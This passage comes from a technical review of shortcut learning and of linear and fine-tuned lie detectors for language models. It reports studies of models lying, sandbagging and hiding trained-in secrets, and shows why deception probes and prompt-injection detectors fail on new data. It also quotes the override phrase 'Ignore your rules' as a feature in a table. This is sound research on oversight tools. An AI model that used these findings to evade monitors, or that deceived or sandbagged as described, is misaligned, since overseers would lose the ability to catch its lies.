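| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.7 | 91.0 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 | 58.6 | 72.9 |

Low worst-group accuracy alone does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because a group may be harder for other reasons. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changed conditions, therefore recommends a comparison with a second model that had enough training data of the same kind as the test examples, using the same examples for both models. The 90.9% on Waterbirds similarly shows that the rare combinations are not too hard to classify.

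Chance also lowers the worst-group score, because that score is a minimum. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in each of 16 groups, and each group has 200 test examples. The lowest of the 16 measured scores will average about 75%. A small gap between the average and the worst group can therefore be due to chance alone.

### Identity terms in comments

For a toxicity detector, the best-known cue is the mention of a group of people. Insults often name their target's religion, race or sexual orientation, so a detector may learn to flag a harmless sentence such as "My gay neighbour bakes bread" because it contains the word "gay." *WILDS* cites 2018 work on this problem by Dixon and colleagues, and its version of CivilComments measures the problem for eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and white). Combining each identity with the two labels,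 toxic and non-toxic, gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

Nobody planted the cue in CivilComments, which makes the benchmark more realistic but harder to interpret. The best worst-group accuracy is still only 72.9%, and it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from identity terms and how much from comments that are difficult or wrongly labelled. *WILDS* measures the drop by comparing the worst group with the average, which cannot separate these causes.

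Test suites are a more direct approach. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short test cases for 29 abilities that a hate speech detector should have, which they chose from earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. They argue that accuracy on held-out data can overstate how well a detector will generalize, because hate speech datasets have systematic gaps and biases. Their tests found serious weaknesses in research models and in two commercial products.

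The most useful cases for an ablation test are pairs of hateful and non-hateful sentences that share words. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) contrasts "I hate women", which a detector should flag, with "I hate pizza", which it should not. Other non-hateful cases quote hateful speech to condemn it. If a detector flags both sentences in a pair, the shared words are probably responsible. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, so even a carefully translated suite tests slightly different cues.

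XSTest applies the same idea to language models that refuse requests. It includes both requests that a model should refuse and safe questions with dangerous-sounding words, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

These suites show which kinds of text a detector gets wrong, but not why. A detector that passes may still rely on a cue that nobody wrote a test for. An ablation test can help explain the errors. If removing "hate" from the detector's features fixes the verdict on "I hate pizza" but makes the detector miss "I hate women", the detector was relying on the word alone.

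### Sentence pairs built to break a rule

For the sentence-pair task of natural language inference, the standard test is HANS. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it around three shortcuts that they suspected:

| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if ... | Example where this is wrong |
|---|---|
| all its words appear in the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor." → "The doctor paid the actor." |
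| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced." → "The actor danced." |
| it is a complete clause or phrase of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." → "The artist slept." |

Training on MultiNLI encourages these shortcuts. The dataset has 2,158 pairs in which the word-overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model can get those 133 right by learning a second shortcut, about negation, while keeping the first.

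For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence patterns in which it works and five in which it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible. Otherwise a model could have rejected "The book read the student" as implausible without comparing it with the other sentence in the pair.

Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right when the suspected shortcuts gave the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the shortcuts gave the wrong one. A merely weak model would have scored closer to the 50% expected from guessing, so such low scores are good evidence that the models followed these shortcuts or very similar rules.

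But the failures were uneven. BERT, the strongest of the four, was right on 39% of the word-overlap cases with a joint subject and on none of those that swapped subject and object. In a joint-subject case, for example, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" doesn't mean that the actor saw the doctor. BERT can distinguish subjects from objects in other tasks, so McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data.

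Half of the HANS examples have "follows" as the right answer, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50%. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracies of 52.4% for an ordinary BERT and 74.5% for RoBERTa, a similar model with more initial training. BERT did better on CivilComments, with a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% compared with 55.7% for RoBERTa. A model that resists one cue better than another model does can therefore be at least as vulnerable to a different cue.

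The main weakness of all these benchmarks is that somebody chose the cue in advance, and most of them have only one. Finding the background cue in Waterbirds shows that an ablation test can detect a strong, familiar cue when the experimenter knows what to look for. But a deception dataset may have a dozen weak, overlapping cues that nobody has listed. Jo and colleagues point to newer work on weak cues and on several cues at once, but researchers still usually use the older benchmarks.

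Waterbirds also contains some mislabelled birds, as Jo and colleagues note. It isn't always clear that the chosen cue is spurious either, as with negation in TruthfulQA. Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI into groups by whether the second sentence contains a negation word, but Holstege and colleagues point out that a classifier may need negation words to do the task properly.

### Which of two features a classifier learns

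The benchmarks show that classifiers can learn a shallow cue, but not how often they rely on it instead of the intended feature. An experiment from August 2026 measured this for 37 features of text, including surface properties such as capital letters, language and numbers, and properties that matter for safety, such as lying, harmfulness and sycophancy.

The method was to make two features match perfectly in the training data and then separate them in the test data. For example, a classifier might learn to distinguish emotional passages full of false statements from neutral, accurate ones. It could do so by tone or by truth, since both fit the training data equally well. The experimenter would then test it on accurate emotional passages and false neutral ones.

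Language models wrote the passages for both classes from the same pool of topics. A second model checked each feature separately, and the experimenter matched the lengths of the test passages. Of the 666 pairs of features, 663 could be combined in all four ways. Training on each of these pairs in both directions (emotional with false, then emotional with accurate) gave 1,326 contests. The main classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and linear probes on the same model's activations, averaged over the passage.

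In one contest, the classifier labelled an accurate emotional passage "emotional" with log-odds of 10.4. It labelled a neutral passage "not emotional" with log-odds of 5.6 (odds of about 270 to 1), although every sentence in it was false, including one that attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. The average of the two, 8.0, is the margin by which the classifier favoured tone over truth.

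A single strength for each feature turned out to predict these margins well:

margin of *A* over *B* ≈ *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*).

In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of their game. To test the formula, the experimenter left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the other pairs, and predicted the winner of the missing pair.

| | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
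|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*, *A* beats *C* | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Rank correlation of the strengths with those on other models | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Average gain in log-odds when the losing feature is made more extreme | 3.7 | 0.22 |

Language and "leetspeak" (writing 4 for a, 3 for e and so on) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. So if a surface cue is perfectly correlated with lying in a training set, a classifier will usually learn the cue.

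For probes, a little algebra explains the ranking. Suppose feature *A* moves the average activations by **u** in one direction or the other, and *B* moves them by **v**. In training the two always occur together, so the probe's weights point along **u** + **v**. A test passage with *A* but not *B* lies at **u** − **v**, and its score is

(**u** + **v**)·(**u** − **v**) = ‖**u**‖² − ‖**v**‖².

The score favours the feature that moves the activations further. If tone moves them by 3 units and truth by 1, the score is 9 − 1 = 8 in favour of tone. Holstege and colleagues found the same bias toward large measurements in synthetic data. It also explains why leetspeak does so well, since it changes nearly every word. Fine-tuning results follow the size of the movement less closely, and some short planted strings were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the activations would suggest.

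Describing the intended feature in the prompt shifted most fine-tuned classifiers toward that feature, though naming some of the strongest features shifted classifiers away from them. The probes hardly changed, even though they read activations from text that came after the description. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned classifiers learned all the safety features more readily, especially harmfulness, and naming the feature helped even for lying, while probes improved less.

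Those results are directly relevant to deception probes, because a probe is the kind of classifier that responds least to a better prompt or a more blatant lie. The results also provide test cases for ablation. Each contest produces a classifier and a measurement of which feature it follows, so an experimenter could run the ablation test on hundreds of these classifiers and count how often it identifies the right feature.

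The contests are more extreme than most real data, where a cue seldom matches the label perfectly. When the experimenter combined six features instead of two, the rankings from probes and fine-tuning agreed less well. In fine-tuned models, reversing a pairing sometimes changed which feature won, as with sycophancy and hedging. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input.

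"Lying" here also meant only that a passage contained a clearly false statement, whether or not the model that wrote it was trying to deceive anyone. A model's own attempt to mislead a user might leave a stronger or weaker trace in its activations.

The experimenter acknowledges that AI systems did most of the work, that nobody reviewed the code in detail, and that the generated passages were only spot-checked. The experimenter thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

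## Checking the verdict on data from other sources

Cross-validation doesn't expose a cue that runs through a whole dataset. An ablation test can expose it only if the experimenter thinks to remove it. Data that someone else collected in a different way provide a check that doesn't depend on guessing the cue.

The new data have to differ from the training data in more than topic. *Rift* (2026) trains a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tests it on another, such as science. All six pairings give an AUROC of 1.000. But the lies on every subject follow the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

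### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, the experimenter trains the detector on all but one of several datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every dataset has been left out once. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used LODO to test detectors of malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in the emails or documents that an AI agent reads. The 18 datasets held about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A logistic regression probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 in LODO. On three other models, the cross-validated scores were at least 0.998 and the LODO scores ranged from 0.829 to 0.920.

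Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison one dataset at a time, though on somewhat different samples:

| Dataset | Accuracy on the official test set | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
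| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (political bias and overridden instructions) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector can get the label right by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from SAE features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. One-class datasets don't fully explain the drop in accuracy under LODO, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix both classes.

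The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from many separately trained classifiers. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so pooling can lower AUROC even when a probe ranks the prompts within each dataset well. Within the mixed datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

LODO can also be too lenient. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so leaving out one while training on the other is an easy test. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack, accuracy on those two datasets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The experimenter must therefore decide which datasets differ enough to count as separate sources.

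### Finding the features that depend on one dataset

The same set of classifiers can show which features depend on a single dataset. Fomin calls the measure coefficient retention:

*r* = minᵢ (*w*₋ᵢ / *w*),

where *w* is a feature's weight when the classifier trains on everything, and *w*₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The minimum picks out the dataset whose absence hurts the feature most. Here is an invented example with three datasets:

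| Feature | Weight with all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore your rules" | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Email headers | −1.5 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.20 |
| "Password" | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.20 |

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. Of the 50 SAE features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Gemma 3 27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

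Low retention is a reason to examine a feature, but it doesn't prove that the feature is shallow. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract passwords, "password" will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, even though it is a reasonable cue for the detector to use. High retention doesn't prove that a feature is sound either, since a shallow cue that every dataset shares would also keep its weight.

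Fomin also ablated the 14 shortcuts found on Llama, and the average AUROC on mixed datasets changed from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features compensated, and so does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The search covered only 50 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features, so the rest could easily include copies of the shortcuts.

Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either. The best, setting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero, gained 0.7 points. Training against an opponent trained to identify the dataset gained 0.4, and various ways of reweighting the examples gained nothing or lost up to a point. Projecting out the 16 directions that best identify the dataset lost 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lost 0.02. The effect on single datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4. As with the erasers discussed earlier, removing a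 cue that correlates with the label can also damage the evidence for the label.

### Deception probes on new kinds of lies

Early tests of deception probes on outside data went well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B with simple factual statements. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They cut off the end of each statement so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true. They then tested the probe on quite different material, including role-played lies, concealed insider trading and sandbagging, and reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

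The ranking held up better than the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 96% of the role-played lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code had set this threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens. With the threshold set from whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

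In August 2026, an experimenter applied the approach to five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the experimenter trained one probe on each of three Apollo datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested it on the other two. Within a dataset, average AUROCs were 0.88 to 0.91. Across datasets, the average of 30 tests was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, where they tended to rank the examples backwards, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273 across the five models. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, so transfer was poor even without those five.

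These results do not refute the original ones. The small models only read replies that the 70B model wrote, so none of them was lying, and the probes learned from one scenario instead of from paired instructions. Within the sandbagging data, even the 1B model's probe scored at least 0.99, which looks suspicious for such a small model. As mentioned earlier, the source of the question alone predicts those labels well.

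The difference in format between the two datasets cannot explain the reversal by itself. A format that all the sandbagging replies share would shift their scores by about the same amount, which cannot reverse their order. A reversal requires a feature that varies within both datasets and correlates with lying in one and with honesty in the other.

The choice of layer may matter too. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a role-play probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.606 on sandbagging, while the score in the August test was 0.157 on the same model. The paper used a layer about halfway through the model, and the August test used one just over a quarter of the way through. The two studies also kept different numbers of replies.

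That study also ran an ablation that reduced the activations to 100 principal components, searched for the ones that transferred best, and retrained the role-play probe on those alone. With about 14 components, the score on sandbagging rose to 0.832. Keeping the components that the original probe weighted most gave no such gain. A language model's descriptions of those components mention forceful phrasing and explicit denials such as "No".

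The 0.832 is weaker evidence than it appears because the search used sandbagging labels. Even if role-played lies and sandbagging had nothing in common, about half of the components would point the same way in both by chance, and the search would keep those. A second selection avoided this problem by having a language model read examples from the role-play data and pick 19 components that seemed to reflect deception in general. With these components, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider-trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. So the original probe probably relied on surface cues, at least in the insider-trading case.

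### Fine-tuned detectors and Liars' Bench

A linear probe may be too simple. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained whole language models to detect lies instead. They asked open models questions neutrally and then again under pressure, such as a threat or an assigned role, and looked for answers that contradicted the first ones. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify replies as lies or not, using half of the lie types for training and the rest for testing.

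AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the untrained model. More variety in the training data did not help, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

Detectors transferred better to data that resembled their training data. A detector trained on models' false claims that they couldn't handle ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) also caught models that pretended to be bad at chess. But detectors trained on factual lies did not catch role-played ones. The published examples suggest some cues that detectors could have used. Before one chess lie, the prompt contains a threat to delete the model if it plays too well, while the prompt for the honest answer does not. A detector that reads the whole conversation could learn to detect the threat.

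Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, tests for this kind of failure with lies that differ in subject and motive. On four of its settings, Moustafa and colleagues compared a probe trained on other lies with one trained on half of the examples from the setting being tested. After each reply from a Mistral model, they asked it "Was your last response deceptive?" and read the activations at that point.

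| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game of persuading the user | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The activations evidently differ between honest and deceptive replies in each setting, but the last column does not show whether deception or a cue causes the difference. Moustafa and colleagues take the 0.12 to mean that the model represents inventing a fact and denying hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe tracks confident claims, which would indicate lying in the training data but honesty here, where the deceptive replies plead ignorance.

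Comparisons across models need care because the benchmark doesn't include every type of lie for every model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) holds out three of the benchmark's types of lie, but only Llama has data for all three, and Gemma has data only for the persuasion game.

### Why transfer fails

Shallow cues are the explanation that an ablation test looks for, but there are at least three others.

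**Noisy labels.** Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels, and about 25% changed. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the hazardous multiple-choice setting of Liars' Bench, and it disputed 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. It is easy to work out how much such errors could matter. If a share *a* of the "lies" are honest and a share *b* of the "honest" answers are lies, and the errors are random, a detector with a true AUROC of *A* will appear to have

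0.5 + (*A* − 0.5)(1 − *a* − *b*).

If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.765. But random errors only pull scores toward 0.5, so they can't produce a score of 0.12 unless *a* and *b* add up to more than 1. They also can't explain why a detector scores 0.95 on the lie types it trained on.

Systematic labeling errors could lead a detector to rely on a shallow cue. If the labels count harmless role-play as lying, a detector can score well by learning to recognize the role, and it will fail on lies that don't involve role-play.

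Hopkins and colleagues showed models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star on a wrong one. Some models chose the starred answer and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. These models may not have access to their own reasons. If the explanation doesn't draw on whatever made the model choose the starred answer, nothing in the model marks the explanation as false, so a lie detector would have nothing to detect.

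In support of this, they report that models judged transcripts better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked about themselves. Part of the advantage may come from the format, since the third-person prompt let the model write out its reasoning, while the plainest self-report prompt asked for a single letter. Cooney and colleagues give better evidence. They found that Llama 3.3 70B confessed to hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have on 17.5% to 20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

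Detectors also fail where noisy labels and lack of access are only small problems, so these two problems cannot fully explain the failures. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a secret, such as the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the secret before the denial. Even so, the balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill-style probes (the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies they classify correctly) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold was again part of the problem. Cooney and colleagues' own "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

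They then induced the gender-secret behaviour with a prompt instead of fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe recovered to 0.85, so fine-tuning had apparently caused its earlier lower score. The other probe stayed at 0.50, so it failed on this behaviour whether the model was trained or prompted to produce it.

A detector may fail on a new kind of lie because the model represents that kind differently. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That choice used the test labels, so some of the gain is luck, but the probe that was best on one half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching the probe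 to the kind of lie still closed only part of the gap to probes trained on the test dataset itself, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary truths and falsehoods scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. They conclude that the model has a general direction for truth, along with more specific ones.

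A probe trained on several kinds of lie can detect all of them even if they have nothing in common, so its success is weak evidence that they share a direction. Suppose one kind of lie moves the activations by **u** and another by **v**, at right angles to each other. A probe trained on the first kind has weights along **u** and cannot detect the second, because **u**·**v** = 0. A probe trained on both has weights along **u** + **v**. It separates the first kind by (**u** + **v**)·**u** = ‖**u**‖² and the second by ‖**v**‖², so it detects both. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones. A better test is to leave one kind of lie out of training and check whether the probe still detects it. The detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained failed this test.

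*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that the format of the prompts caused the poor transfer to sycophancy. It reports 0.83 on a Gemma model, using identical templates for both tasks and a probe restricted to directions that the tasks share. The restriction may have helped as much as the templates did, so this result doesn't establish that the format was the cause.

### An ablation that could tell them apart

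These explanations predict different results if the experimenter removes a suspected cue and then scores the detector on two sources instead of one. For role-play and sandbagging, the test could go like this:

1. Look for cues that vary within both datasets, such as denials, confident claims and length. The features that the role-play probe weights most are a good place to start.
2. Fit the within-class eraser described earlier on the role-play replies, apply it to both datasets, and retrain the probe on role-play.
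3. Score it on new role-play scenarios and on sandbagging.
4. Repeat with random directions, and again on only those replies whose labels several judges agree on.

| Explanation | Score on role-play | Score on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| A shallow cue hid a signal that both kinds of lie share | Falls, but stays above chance | Rises above 0.5 |
| The two kinds of lie have separate signals | Stays high | Stays near 0.5 |
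| Many labels are randomly wrong | Changes little until the labels are cleaned | Changes little until the labels are cleaned |
| The model has no internal sign that it is lying | Falls to chance | Stays near 0.5 |

A higher score on sandbagging after the cues are removed would be the most convincing result, because damage from the removal is unlikely to improve a detector on data it has never seen. A high score on role-play with no transfer to sandbagging is much harder to interpret, because the probe would produce the same result if it relied on a second cue that nobody listed or if sandbagging were a separate kind of deception. To help distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could write role-played lies and sandbagging in the same format, with the same questions and the same mix of denials and claims, and see whether the probe still fails on sandbagging.

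## Repairing a detector that fails the test

When a detector turns out to rely on a shallow cue, the choice of repair depends on how much the tester knows about that cue. If the tester can label the cue in every example, rebalancing the training data is usually enough to weaken it. Without labels, a person may still be able to recognize the cue inside the detector and remove it. If nobody knows what the cue is, the tester has to guess which evidence will carry over to new data. (Pruning a test set, as described earlier, gives a fairer score but leaves the detector as it was.)

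### When the tester can label the cue

Suppose most deceptive answers in a dataset are long and most honest ones are short. Dividing the answers by length and honesty gives four groups, of which the short deceptive and long honest ones are rare. The simplest repair is to discard answers at random from the three larger groups until all four are the size of the smallest, and retrain the detector. Length then no longer predicts the label. But this can waste most of the data. In Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, a balanced training set would have 224 of the original 4,795.

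Sampling each group equally often avoids the waste but does not always work. On MultiNLI, where negation is the cue, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% with this method, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training. The network seems to have fitted the rare group at the expense of the others.

Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), changes the emphasis as training proceeds. It looks for the detector weights *θ* that achieve

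min over *θ* of max over *g* of *L*_g(*θ*),

where *L*_g is the average loss, a measure of error, on the training examples in group *g*. Suppose the two common groups each make up 45% of the data and have a loss of 0.1, while the two rare groups each make up 5% and have losses of 0.9 and 0.6. Ordinary training sees an average loss of 0.165 and has little reason to change anything. Group DRO sees 0.9. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the loss on that group is high, and takes larger training steps on examples from heavily weighted groups.

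This method can fail when a large network memorizes its training data, because every group's loss is then close to zero and none is clearly the highest. On CelebA, ordinary training and Group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with standard settings. With a strong penalty on large weights, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Sagawa and colleagues also added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the group's size and *C* is a constant, because small groups are easier to memorize. This raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

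Deep feature reweighting needs much less computation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network normally, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set with groups of equal size. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The table compares worst-group accuracies, in percent, including results they took from earlier papers.

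| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Balanced subset | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 89.1 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | not reported | 69.9 | 70.1 |

The new last layer lowered average accuracy on all four benchmarks by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Some loss is expected because the cue helped on the common groups.

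Retraining only the last layer can work only if the earlier layers still carry the real signal. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this with a network trained on pictures of birds whose background always matched the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. The network had learned to recognize birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. In another set of images, each picture of a car or truck was paired with a handwritten digit that was easier to recognize and always matched the vehicle. The network's features did not reliably identify the vehicle. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) also reports that networks sometimes discard important information toward the last layer. Its method fits the new classifier on features chosen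 from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

A linear probe on a language model is a last layer in this sense, so repairing a deception probe means refitting it on balanced groups. The language model was not trained on the probe's dataset, so bias in that dataset cannot have erased the signal from the model's activations. The signal may still be weak at the layer the probe uses, which is a reason to try several layers.

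The main obstacle is the need for group labels. Group DRO needs one for every training example, while deep feature reweighting needs them only for the small balanced set. Both methods become impractical with several cues because the data is split into too many groups. Five yes-or-no cues and two classes define 64 groups, so a dataset of 2,000 answers has about 31 per group on average, and many of the rare combinations will be empty.

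Rare groups also make it hard to tell which repair worked best. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repairs on image classifiers with little data and a very strong cue, and left the cue in the validation data they used to choose settings. Published comparisons often use validation data with plenty of rare examples. Delzer and Bender found that the choice of settings became unreliable without them. For example, if a group has only 20 validation examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 9 points. An automatic tool for assigning group labels also worked poorly when groups were very unequal in size. The most consistent repair, and the only one that needed no group labels, adds copies of the training images edited so that the cue no longer goes with the label.

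### When a person can recognize the cue

Balancing is impossible if the cue and the label always occur together. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) tested a repair for this case on short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could score perfectly by detecting either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

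Their method, Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), goes as follows:

1. Train the classifier on a language model's activations.
2. Find the sparse autoencoder features that most affect its accuracy.
3. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature most, along with the words that the feature makes more likely, and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
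5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, step 2 found 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including many that concerned gendered language. The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched each person's profession and gender. Ideally, the answers match gender 50% of the time.

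| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender figure fell slightly after retraining, although the shortcut could have returned because gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training data. The remaining activations evidently contained little gender information that the classifier could easily use. The researchers also removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data. This gave the same overall accuracy but only 62.9% in the worst group, so human judgement did at least as well as selecting features using labels.

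However, gender is an easy cue to recognize, and the researchers had chosen it themselves. In a deception probe, a person could probably spot a feature for stage directions or threats in the prompt, but a feature for denials would be harder to judge because liars and honest people both deny things.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 models. Removing features raised worst-group accuracy from 4.1% to 43.7% on the 2B model and from 23.4% to 67.9% on the 9B model. Retraining raised it further, to 92.4% and 90.3% respectively. Marks and colleagues treated retraining as optional, but it produced about half of the total gain on the 2B model.

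One possible reason is that removing features moved all the scores toward one profession. After the removal, the 2B model's answers matched gender only 51.6% of the time, so the gender cue was mostly gone, but overall accuracy was only 72.8%. A classifier that answers "professor" unless the evidence for nursing is overwhelming would produce figures like these. If so, moving the threshold would fix much of the problem, and reporting AUROC would reveal it. A probe restricted to a few autoencoder features reached 87.5% and 91.0%, so SHIFT's slower search for influential features may be unnecessary.

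Reading features takes time, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model. Its agreement with hand labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They score a repair by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

*S* = (*A*_removed − *A*_original) / (*A*_balanced − *A*_original),

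where each *A* is an accuracy on balanced data. For the experiment on Pythia, without retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, adopted a version that chooses the features with a probe for the cue, so it needs labels for the cue but no judge. Scores are much lower in this version. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin reports that a widely used autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.174 with ten features removed and 0.351 with 500. Chanin also found that the score sometimes fell as an autoencoder received more training, and advises against using it to compare autoencoders, so someone planning a repair cannot use it to choose one. This criticism applies to the benchmark and not to SHIFT, which relies on a person's judgement and can retrain the classifier afterwards.

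### When nobody knows the cue

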